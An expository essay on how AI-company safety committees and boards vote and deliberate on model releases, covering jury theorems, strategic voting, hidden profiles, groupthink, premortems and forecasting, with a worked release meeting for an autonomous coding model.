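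| Votes required | Unsafe models approved, independent errors | Unsafe models approved, shared briefing | Safe models approved, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 20.1% | 70.3% |
| Five of five | 0.24% | 20.0% | 41.0% |

Unanimity now approves about 80 times as many unsafe models as it did when the errors were independent. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority blocks nearly half of the safe models a majority would approve, and prevents hardly any unsafe approvals. If half of the models are safe and approving an unsafe one does 10 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, the four-of-five rule has a total harm of 115 per 100 decisions on the earlier scale, compared with 50 for refusing every model. A committee in this position should postpone the vote and get a second briefing from someone who did not write the first.

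In this example, a four-to-one vote is much stronger evidence that the model is safe than a unanimous yes. A misleading briefing leads every member to vote yes, so a single no vote proves that the briefing was sound, and the odds that the model is safe are then 343 to 1. After a unanimous yes, the odds are only about 2 to 1, because a misleading briefing would have produced the same vote. Real briefings seldom mislead everyone with certainty, and a rule that accepted a four-to-one vote but rejected a unanimous yes would be absurd. But a chair who sees quick agreement on a hard question should ask what the members read and who wrote it.

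The usual way to repair the theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to assume that members' votes are independent given their common causes, and that members are right more often than not in most, but not all, circumstances. Accuracy still rises with group size, but only towards the probability that the evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way. This limit is 80 per cent in the committee's case. If OpenAI's safety committee depends on evidence that passes through one executive, adding directors cannot correct what that executive misses.

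### Voting against one's own evidence

So far we have assumed that each member votes for the answer their own evidence supports, which game theorists call sincere voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that under a unanimity rule, even people who share a goal may have good reason to vote against their own evidence.

Suppose a committee member has seen a worrying test result. Under unanimity, her vote affects the decision only if the other four vote yes, because a single no blocks the release. She can therefore assume that they have. If they voted sincerely, four members have found favourable evidence and only she has found a problem. With even prior odds, the odds that the model is safe are then 12.7 to 1. If she considers blocking a safe model as bad as releasing an unsafe one, she should vote yes despite her own evidence.

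Her reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely. If everyone reasons as she does, all five will vote yes regardless of what they have seen, and their votes will carry no information about safety. The equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, lies between sincere voting and always voting yes. In the five-member committee, a member with a warning votes yes about 58 per cent of the time, and a member with favourable evidence always does. Each member therefore votes yes on 87.5 per cent of safe models and 70.8 per cent of unsafe ones. Four yes votes from the others multiply the odds of safety by (0.875/0.708)⁴, or about 7/3, which exactly offsets one private warning and leaves a member who has one indifferent between yes and no.

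In this equilibrium, the unanimous committee approves 17.8 per cent of unsafe models and only 51.2 per cent of safe ones. A simple majority with sincere voting does better on both, approving 16.3 per cent of unsafe models and 83.7 per cent of safe ones. Under the unanimity rule, adding members raises the share of unsafe models approved, to about 21 per cent with 12 members and towards 23 per cent as the committee keeps growing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that larger juries could also be more likely to convict an innocent defendant when they had to be unanimous.

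Their model gives each juror only two possible pieces of evidence, one pointing to guilt and one to innocence. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) let the evidence range from very weak to very strong, and noted that the same analysis applies to a board of directors judging an investment. Each voter then votes yes if their evidence is stronger than their cut-off. Duggan and Martinelli found that in very large groups, the probability of a mistake falls to zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, except unanimity. They assumed, however, that voters had the same goals and that their evidence was independent given the truth.

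This argument counts against a rule stricter than the committee's members think justified, but it does not show that unanimity is always bad. If the woman with the worrying result considers an unsafe approval 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, odds of 12.7 to 1 that the model is safe are too low for her, so she votes no. A member with favourable evidence still votes yes, because five favourable findings would make the odds 69 to 1. No member then has a reason to vote against their own evidence, and the committee approves only 0.24 per cent of unsafe models. Majority rule would create the opposite problem for a very cautious committee, whose members might vote no despite favourable evidence. A board and the people who will vote should therefore agree on how much worse an unsafe approval is than a needless refusal before the board chooses the threshold.

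*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested in a laboratory whether real people reason this way. Subjects in groups of three or six decided by majority or unanimity. Each saw a private clue that was right 70 per cent of the time, the same accuracy as in the committee example. Under unanimity, subjects whose clue pointed to innocence still voted to convict about 36 per cent of the time in groups of three and 48 per cent in groups of six. The theory predicted 31 and 65 per cent. Many people did vote against their own evidence, but group size affected their votes less than the theory predicted.

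That difference greatly affects the group's decision, because all six members have to vote the same way. A group of six would convict an innocent defendant about 19 per cent of the time at the predicted rate, but less than 7 per cent of the time at the observed rate. The experiment therefore found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. The subjects were playing for small sums with coloured balls, so the result may not hold for directors of an AI company, who may think harder about when their votes matter or may never consider it.

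### What discussion changes

If the woman with the warning can tell the others before they vote, she no longer has to guess what they know. Duggan and Martinelli note that in the two-clue model, a single non-binding straw vote is enough for people with the same goals to share all their information. All five then know how many findings are favourable and how many are unfavourable, and they agree on what to do.

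After discussion of this kind, the voting rule hardly matters. If every member considers the two errors equally bad, a committee that sees three favourable findings and two warnings will approve the release unanimously. It will approve 16.3 per cent of unsafe models even if its rule requires five votes. The rule would look strict to outsiders but would not make the committee more cautious.

The threshold matters again if members weigh the errors differently. Suppose the five members' cost ratios are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 20, and they share all their evidence honestly. Under majority rule, the committee releases a model once the member with a ratio of 2 is satisfied, so three favourable findings are enough. A four-of-five rule also requires the consent of the member with a ratio of 5, who wants four favourable findings. Unanimity adds the member with a ratio of 20, who wants all five. Raising the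 threshold mainly gives power to the committee's more cautious members, so it matters a lot who they are.

However, differences of this kind also discourage honesty. A director who wants to release the model may keep quiet about a small problem, knowing that mentioning it would make the most cautious colleague vote no. Requiring everyone's agreement gives people a reason to hide whatever might prompt a veto, although it is often said to make a group listen to everyone. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity did not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had believed.

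*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added discussion and mistrials to the theory. Real juries usually have to be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a split jury can lead to a new trial. A juror's vote therefore matters both when all the others want to convict and when all the others want to acquit. The first suggests guilt and the second suggests innocence, so a juror has much less reason to ignore the evidence. A safety committee could similarly require unanimity either to release a model or to cancel it, and order more tests if the members disagree.

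Experiments mostly suggest that discussion helps. Guarnaschelli and her colleagues let some groups hold a straw vote, and most subjects used it to report their clue honestly. In a later experiment, published by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv in 2011, groups of nine could exchange written messages before voting. The subjects generally told each other the truth, and their groups reached similar decisions under majority, supermajority and unanimity rules. But these subjects were strangers and didn't have to worry about how a boss would react. Discussion can also spread a persuasive error, so the order in which members speak and write down their views matters too.

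### Vetoes, absences and abstentions

A unanimity rule gives a veto to every member, including the least informed. A company can instead combine a majority vote with a veto for one well-informed person, such as the head of risk. If that person is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the committee, the combination approves 1.6 per cent of unsafe models and 75.3 per cent of safe ones. It therefore approves fewer unsafe models and more safe ones than the four-of-five rule. If the veto holder is right only 70 per cent of the time, the combination approves 4.9 per cent of unsafe models and 58.6 per cent of safe ones, both higher than under the four-of-five rule.

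The gain from a veto depends on the veto holder having a separate source of evidence. A head of risk who relies on the same misleading briefing as the committee will approve the same dangerous models.

Rules on attendance can undo a carefully chosen threshold. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of a board's directors must be present, and a majority of those present can act for the board. On a seven-member board such as Anthropic's, three directors can therefore pass a motion at a meeting of four, unless the company's own rules require more. If each director is independently right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of all seven will be right 87 per cent of the time, while a three-to-one vote has a margin of only two. An executive could also schedule the meeting for a day when the most sceptical directors are travelling.

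Requiring a fixed number of yes votes prevents this, but it also makes an absence count as a no vote. If each member of the five-person committee misses 10 per cent of votes, the share of safe models that get four yes votes falls from 52.8 to 39.1 per cent. When a decision can wait a day, the committee should let absent members vote remotely once they have read the same papers. For more urgent decisions, it needs the named deputies in its response table.

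A member who doesn't understand the question may do more good by abstaining. Suppose three members are right 70 per cent of the time and two are only guessing. The majority is right 72.1 per cent of the time if all five vote, but 78.4 per cent of the time if the two guessers abstain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in general, adding weaker members to a group helps only if the benefit of having more people to outvote errors outweighs the fall in average skill.

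Members can also abstain to avoid blame. A director who suspects that a popular release is dangerous might abstain to avoid offending the chief executive. If the rule counts only votes cast, the abstention makes approval easier, since three yes votes, one no and one abstention amount to a 75 per cent majority. The rules should require members to give a reason for each abstention, and the number of yes votes needed for approval should stay the same however many members abstain. Members with a conflict of interest should not vote, and a substitute without one should take their place.

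### When no majority forms

Every voting rule needs a default for when a motion fails, and the default can matter more than the threshold. If four of five committee members must agree to release a model, a three-to-two split keeps it inside the company. If four of five must agree to withdraw a model already on the market, the same split leaves it there. If members judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, a committee that needs four votes to withdraw a model would withdraw only 52.8 per cent of dangerous models. If it instead needed four votes to keep a model on the market, only 3.1 per cent of dangerous models would stay there.

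A company should word the question so that the less harmful result follows if voters can't agree. For example, it could approve a risky model for six months and require a new vote to extend the approval. Letting approval expire would be a poor default for a model that a hospital depends on, unless a replacement was ready.

Boards with an even number of members can tie. OpenAI's board would have tied over Sam Altman's dismissal if one vote had gone the other way. Some boards give the chair a casting vote to break ties, but if the chair is also the chief executive, a casting vote gives management a second vote on its own proposal. On a safety question, it is usually better to treat a tie as a refusal and set a date for another vote.

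### Open and secret ballots

Members who vote aloud one after another lose much of their independence. Suppose each member votes for the answer that seems more likely given their own evidence and the earlier votes, and follows their own evidence if both answers seem equally likely. If the first two vote yes, the third will also vote yes even after finding a problem, because two favourable signs outweigh one warning. The remaining members then vote yes for the same reason.

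When members vote in turn on an unsafe model, there is a 9 per cent chance (0.3²) that the first two both wrongly approve it and everyone else follows. A unanimity rule therefore lets through 9 per cent of unsafe models, compared with 0.24 per cent in a simultaneous vote. The four-of-five rule lets through 12.8 per cent instead of 3.1, and a simple majority 18.1 per cent instead of 16.3. Voting in turn weakens strict rules most because they depend on several members reaching the same conclusion separately. Members should therefore reveal their votes simultaneously, as American drug advisers now do.

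Secret ballots protect a director who might otherwise hesitate to oppose a founder who could remove her, or a chief executive whose goodwill she needs. But if nobody ever learns how she voted, shareholders, regulators and courts cannot hold her responsible. A recorded vote also lets a dissenting director prove later that she objected.

A committee can get most of the benefits of both secret and open voting by holding one vote of each kind. A secret straw vote before discussion shows how many members have doubts without identifying them. In the open vote that follows, members vote simultaneously and the minutes record each member's reasons. Written reasons would also discourage strategic voting, because a member who had seen a serious warning would have to explain why she voted for release. On a committee of three, a secret vote gives little protection, since colleagues can usually guess who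 cast a lone no vote.

### Giving experts more votes

If some members are more accurate than others, giving them equal votes wastes information. When members' errors are independent, the best weight for a member who is right with probability *p* is proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A member who is right 90 per cent of the time should have about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70 per cent of the time. On a committee with one such expert and four ordinary members, the expert's choice should win unless all four vote against it.

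With those weights, the committee is right 91.7 per cent of the time. With equal votes, it is right 89.0 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the expert alone. The gain is small and depends on identifying the expert correctly. If the supposed expert is right only 70 per cent of the time, the weighted rule reduces the committee's accuracy from 83.7 to 76.6 per cent. The extra weight is worthwhile only if the company is at least about 72 per cent sure of the expert's superior skill.

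Few boards can be sure enough of a member's accuracy to justify giving that member's vote extra weight. After 20 decisions, a member's measured accuracy would still have a standard error of around 10 percentage points, and a board may never learn whether a model it refused to approve was safe. A loud or famous member may also get extra weight informally, without any check on their accuracy. It is usually better to give everyone one vote and use experts' knowledge in other ways, such as by having them question the testers in front of the board. A company with good records of its board members' forecasts on smaller questions would have a stronger case for weighting votes.

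### Three or more options

A committee that also considers options between release and refusal needs a different ballot. Under plurality voting, each member picks one, and the option with the most votes wins. If two members want a full release and the other three each want a different kind of delay, the full release wins even though most of the committee opposes it.

Comparing the options two at a time does not always solve the problem. Suppose three directors rank them as follows:

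| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Full release | Limited release | More testing |
| Director 2 | Limited release | More testing | Full release |
| Director 3 | More testing | Full release | Limited release |

Director 3 might think a limited release has most of the danger of a full one and little of the benefit. Directors 1 and 3 then prefer a full release to a limited one, Directors 1 and 2 prefer a limited release to more testing, and Directors 2 and 3 prefer more testing to a full release. Every option loses to another by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which a group can have circular preferences even though each member's ranking is consistent.

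A chair who knows the rankings can exploit the cycle by saving their preferred option for the final vote, where it will win. If the committee first compares full and limited release, full release wins, and then loses to more testing. If it first compares limited release with more testing, limited release wins, and then loses to full release. The committee should therefore settle the order before it knows who prefers what, or use a method that considers all the options at once.

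One such method is approval voting, in which members mark every option they would accept and the option with the most marks wins. Mahendra Prasad, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for it in a 2019 talk. In his example, two of three friends prefer pepperoni pizza to cheese but would eat either, and the third will eat only cheese. Pepperoni wins a majority vote, but cheese wins under approval voting because all three accept it. In the directors' case, limited release would win if Director 1 accepted either kind of release and the other two accepted only their first choices.

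The two methods can also produce different winners in much larger groups. Prasad compared polls of Republican voters from before the party chose its 2016 presidential candidate. From July 2015 on, Donald Trump was always the most common first choice, but he never led when voters marked every candidate they were willing to support. In the last two polls before he secured the nomination, he would have come last, or tied for last, under approval voting. These were polls, however, and voters might have marked more or fewer names in a real approval election.

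Approval voting avoids cycles because it counts marks instead of comparing pairs, but members still have to decide which options are acceptable enough to mark. If all three directors mark only their favourite, the result is a three-way tie. A director who wants more testing might not mark limited release, even though she finds it acceptable, to improve her favourite's chances. Such tactics are easy on a small board whose members know one another's views. The winner may also have too little support to justify a dangerous step. A safety committee could use approval voting to choose the leading proposal, break ties in favour of the more cautious option, and then require that proposal to pass the usual four-of-five vote.

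When the options lie along a scale, such as how many weeks to delay a release, the committee can take the median. If five members propose delays of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 26 weeks, the median is 4. The member who wants 26 weeks cannot raise the result by asking for 52. If every member prefers options closer to their own favourite, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and the median beats any other delay in a majority vote.

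Even a yes-or-no decision may depend on several judgements. Suppose a release is justified only if the tests were good enough to reveal a danger and the safeguards can withstand an attack. One of five committee members accepts both claims, two accept only the first, and two accept only the second. If the committee votes on each claim separately, both pass by three votes to two and the release is approved, but a direct vote on the release would reject it by four to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the more reliable method depends, roughly, on whether members are better at judging the separate claims or the conclusion. A committee should choose its method before the vote, because otherwise the chair can pick the one that gives the result they want.

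## Running the discussion before the vote

A vote combines what members believe at the end of a discussion, and the discussion can leave them further from the truth than they were at the start. Real groups share much less of their evidence than the simplest theory of voting predicts, even when nobody has a reason to hide anything. In that theory, one honest straw vote is enough for colleagues to share all their evidence.

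### Facts that only one person knows

A hidden profile is a decision in which group members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985) created one in a laboratory for *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students in groups of four chose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. In some of these groups, each member also saw all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones, which made B look better than he was. Together, the four members still had every fact.

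Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A. Only 18 per cent of the other 38 groups did, although the researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might have different information. In the groups whose descriptions made B look better than he was, support for him rose from 61 per cent of members before the discussion to 75 per cent afterwards. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but not significantly more of his faults.

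Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. A fact all four members know will come up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact only one member knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and at that stage few members prefer A.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) also cites this result. The figure must compare odds, because groups usually solve 20 to 30 per cent of hidden profiles, and an eighth of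 even a perfect success rate would be only 12.5 per cent. If fully informed groups succeed 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1), groups with a hidden profile would succeed about 33 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 2).

According to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), the meta-analysis also found that the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the proportion of unique facts the group mentioned, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on them. A chair should therefore try to get every fact mentioned once, and worry less about how long the group discusses each. These are correlations, so abler groups may simply share more facts and also make better decisions. But *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch) found the same general pattern in 72 studies covering 4,795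 groups.

Groups can choose badly even when their members share the same goal. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which members had identical preferences and were paid for good choices, yet most groups chose an inferior option. Longer meetings may not help much. Sharika and her colleagues recorded 44 groups choosing a university lecturer, and the 23 that chose correctly did not talk for reliably longer than the rest.

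Groups can share every fact and still choose badly, because people judge new facts by whether they fit the choice they have already made. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would still fail if every fact came up. In another experiment they describe, 40 per cent of groups solved the problem when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7 per cent when they exchanged preferences first. Yet in 14 of the 17 discussions that Nicholson and colleagues analysed closely, members opened by asking each other for their choices. Some members also pretended to recognise facts that were not on their sheets. Directors who don't want to look ignorant may do the same when a colleague mentions a test result they have never seen.

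### Early speakers and like-minded groups

The first person to speak can strongly influence a group's decision. In *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?*, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) watched small teams solve mathematics problems. On 94 per cent of the problems, the team's final answer was the first one anybody suggested. Dominant people tended to speak first, although they were no better at mathematics.

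Discussion also tends to make like-minded groups more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie asked residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, to discuss climate policy and two other political questions in groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the Boulder groups had mostly become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

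Moving to a more extreme view after discussion can be justified. Stasser and Titus give an example with seven arguments for an option and four against. Each of three members knows all four arguments against it but only five of those in favour. They start with a weak preference for the option and should become more confident once they learn all seven. Board members who have read only the same briefing start with the same information. If they become much more confident during the discussion and nobody has added a new fact, they have probably only reassured each other.

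### Groupthink and two decisions about Cuba

The best-known account of bad group decisions is psychologist Irving Janis's *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), which argues that members of a close-knit group can want unanimity so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. One of its main examples is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. The fallback plan was for the exiles to escape to mountains about 80 miles away, across swamps.

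John F. Kennedy had approved the plan after several meetings with able advisers. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, opposed it in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later regretted his silence. The advisers also misunderstood each other. A military review had given an earlier version of the plan a "fair chance" of success, and the general in charge later said he had meant about 30 per cent.

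Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when many of the same people had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak more freely. They split into groups, wrote papers arguing for either an air strike or a naval blockade, and criticised each other's drafts. An air strike had seemed the likely choice on the first day, but Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union removed the missiles.

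Janis's comparison of the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence than it seems. He knew how both decisions had ended when he judged the discussions. Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy during the missile crisis, attributed its peaceful end to "plain dumb luck". Kennedy also settled the crisis partly through a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which he worked out with a smaller group and hid from most of the committee. In 1998, the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer argued from newly available records that Kennedy's political worries explained the Bay of Pigs better than groupthink did.

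Experiments have given groupthink theory little support. According to *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, textbook writers and journalists quickly adopted the idea, though little research tested it. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Matie Flowers found that how close group members were made no difference to how well they discussed a problem. But groups proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts when their leader held back an opinion and encouraged others to speak. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions on 64 groups, and his results fully supported only two. Boards therefore have better reason to ask the chair to speak last than to worry that directors like each other. Speaking last helps less if everyone already knows what the chair wants, as they usually will when the chair is also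 the chief executive.

### Writing down estimates

Members can protect their independence by writing down their views before anyone speaks. However, people tend to defend an option they have already chosen. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study in which groups did worse at hidden profiles if members had decided beforehand. A sensible compromise is to ask members for the facts they consider important and a probability of harm, but not for a vote. The secretary can circulate the facts first and hold back the probabilities.

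The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps estimates private throughout. Experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons without names, and then answer again. In an early trial, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. This convergence does not show that the final estimates were more accurate.

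Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies comparing Delphi's accuracy with that of other methods. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. It was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Many of these studies used students and questions with known answers, so the advantage may be different for experts judging a new kind of AI model. Delphi also takes days, so it is better suited to setting a risk threshold than to handling an incident.

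Structured expert judgement adds a test of the experts. In mathematician Roger Cooke's version, experts first give ranges for quantities whose true values the organiser knows. If they are 90 per cent sure of each range, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow then get more weight on the real question. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies and found that in 26 of them, these weights predicted held-back answers better than equal weights did. Cooke has an interest in his own method, but predicting held-back answers is a fair test. An AI company could easily build such a record by asking its experts to predict its models' test scores before each test. The results would show whose estimates deserve attention, even if every director still had one vote.

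### Dissent, real and assigned

A group that disagrees at the start usually looks harder for evidence. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave a hiring problem to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member preferred the right candidate at first. But disagreement alone is not a reliable remedy. Stasser and Titus had also divided some of their groups between two wrong candidates, and those groups chose the right one only 12 per cent of the time.

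If nobody disagrees, the chair can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. The results are mixed. In one experiment described by Nicholson and colleagues, members told to argue for different candidates mentioned more unique facts but chose no better. In another, devil's advocacy improved the decision but caused more personal friction. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that a person who really disagreed led colleagues to think of more original arguments than someone assigned to disagree, whose objections they could dismiss as part of the exercise. A chair should therefore look for the member whose private estimate differs most from the others, and appoint an advocate only if all the estimates are close.

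Competing teams go further by giving different people time to build a case for each option, as Kennedy's advisers did. The choice of team members matters. In 1976, the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its analysis of Soviet forces. The organisers chose people who already thought the CIA was too complacent. Team B reached alarming conclusions, and predicted that the Soviet Union would have more than twice as many of one type of bomber as it turned out to have. If a company asked its most worried employees to write one paper and its sales staff to write the other, it would learn little it couldn't have guessed. It would do better to assign people to the teams at random.

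### Imagining that the decision has failed

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, the leader tells the group to imagine that its plan has failed badly. Members separately write down why, then take turns reading out one reason each. People find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine than to tell the boss that the plan is bad.

The premortem is more popular than its evidence warrants. Collins, in *The premortem*, notes that the method's most famous statistic is often misquoted. In a 1989 experiment, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it. Klein's article said that this made people better at identifying reasons correctly, but the researchers had not checked whether the reasons were good. Later work is more encouraging. Collins describes a study of 101 experienced managers and engineers,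 in which teams that used a premortem identified more risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed did. *Improving Planning*, a thesis, reports that teams of Army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem, and took no longer to plan.

It is less clear that premortems improve decisions. In studies with 2,345 participants, summarised in Gandhi's *Problems with Premortems* (2021), imagining failure reduced people's overconfidence, but they blamed the failure more on things outside their control and did no more than others to improve their results.

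Nicholson and colleagues tried a similar exercise on groups that had already chosen a job candidate. In their first study, 11 of the 25 groups that had chosen wrongly switched to the best candidate, but 18 of the 31 that had chosen correctly switched away from him. The number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24. The results looked much better in a second study, which used a harder problem and a comparison group. After the exercise, 10 of 33 groups corrected a wrong choice, while none of the 26 comparison groups did. But this analysis left out every group that had been right at first, so it could not show how many of them the exercise would have misled.

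These results suggest that imagining failure makes a group doubt whatever it has just decided, whether or not the decision was right. A safety committee can correct for this by running the exercise twice, once imagining that a release caused serious harm and once imagining that a delay was a mistake. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, held them quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record, for fear of leaks. A committee that has to account for its decisions should keep a record, but it can list the risks and what it did about them without naming who raised each one.

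### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting research has measured these effects in predictions of real events. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of people estimated the probability of events such as a government falling by a certain date. The usual measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. In its simplest version, someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better.

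The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that about an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that people in teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. Team members discussed questions online over weeks but each gave a separate forecast. When the project combined its forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, it beat the tournament's comparison group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. These margins reflect all the project's methods together.

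The project also made its combined forecasts more extreme, because when people reach the same view from separate evidence, the group should be more confident than any one member. Board members who depend on a single briefing don't have separate evidence, so the board should leave the average of their forecasts as it is.

Even two minutes of training may help busy officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that it significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. But forecasting tournaments favour questions that can be answered within months, and a committee may never learn whether a one-in-a-thousand estimate was right. Discussion doesn't always settle such questions either. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about risks to humanity. Afterwards, the median AI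 expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median forecaster with an excellent record put it at 0.38 per cent.

### AI systems as advisers and members

AI systems can help individuals with this kind of judgement. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found that giving forecasters a language model to consult improved their accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent compared with giving them a much weaker one. Surprisingly, the gain was similar when the assistant had been instructed in a way that made it overconfident. A language model can also play devil's advocate, a role people may avoid for fear of harming their careers. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found signs that a language model in this role helped groups judge better when to trust a computer's recommendation.

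Groups made up only of AI systems also have trouble pooling information split among their members, as the students choosing a president did. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, some adapted from the human experiments. Across 15 language models, groups solved about 30 per cent of the tasks when each member held part of the information, whereas a single model with all of it solved about 81 per cent. Newer models may do better, but *Consilience* (2026) still warns that groups of AI agents can amplify shared errors or agree too early on a persuasive wrong answer, and that more agents or more rounds of discussion do not guarantee better reasoning. If one model can read all the documents, giving them to that model makes more sense than staging a debate between several.

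The larger danger for a human committee is that every member consults the same model. If five directors each ask it to summarise a 200-page safety report, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

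If an AI company's directors use the company's own AI assistant, it may share the faults of the model under review. Members should write down their own estimates before they consult any AI system, and tell each other which system they used. A good task for the system is to compare the main briefing with the original test records and list what the briefing left out, since a person can check each item.

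### A two-hour meeting on a release

Suppose a safety committee of five must decide whether to release a model that writes and runs software on its own. Approval takes four votes, and the committee decided months ago to accept at most a 3 per cent chance of a serious incident in the first six months. In the timetable below, members share facts before they state preferences, and each member has something different to read. Telling members who has which information is one of the few measures that improved both information sharing and decisions in the experiments that Nicholson and colleagues reviewed.

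| When | What happens | Reason | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days before | The head of risk and an outside evaluator send separate papers. Each member also reads one set of original records, and everyone knows who has which | Members need some evidence that did not come from one author | The papers arrive the night before, or share whole paragraphs |
| One day before | Each member sends the secretary the most important facts and a private estimate of the risk | Nobody has yet heard the chair or a confident colleague | All the estimates match the number in management's summary |
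| First 40 minutes | Members report facts in turn, without preferences. The chair only asks questions | Facts that one person holds come out before anyone has a position to defend | Members read the summary back to each other |
| Next 25 minutes | Members question the testers and the evaluator without their managers | Staff can describe doubts that a report left out | An executive answers for them |
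| Next 20 minutes | Premortems on a harmful release and on a mistaken delay | Members can criticise either option without seeming disloyal | The list of risks is the same as last time, and no plan ever changes |
| Next 10 minutes | Members write new estimates, and the secretary shows both sets | The committee can see whether discussion changed anyone's mind | The numbers never move, at any meeting |
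| Next 15 minutes | Members compare the options, with the chair last, and vote simultaneously | Nobody can follow an earlier vote | The launch invitations have already gone out |
| Last 10 minutes | Dissenters write down their reasons and what they expect to happen | Somebody can check later whether they were right | The minutes record only a "full discussion" |

Before the meeting, the members estimate the risk at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 15 per cent. The median, 2 per cent, is within the limit. During the round of facts, the member who read the test records mentions that the testers stopped every run after two hours. The member who read the product plan then says that customers will be able to leave the model working overnight. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean that nobody has tested the model the way customers will use it. The lead tester confirms this and adds that her team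 asked for longer runs but did not get enough computing time.

The second estimates are 5, 6, 8, 10 and 15 per cent. Even the lowest is now above the limit, which rules out a full release. The premortem on delay produces a useful objection, that several customers need the model to repair a security flaw this month. The committee therefore considers a release to 50 customers, with each run limited to two hours. The median estimate of the risk for that option is 2 per cent. Four members vote for it and one votes against.

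The dissenter writes that the limit won't work, because customers will set up programs to restart the model whenever it stops. She expects at least one of the 50 to do so within a month. The committee asks the head of security to check the usage records after 30 days and agrees to suspend the release if the dissenter is right.

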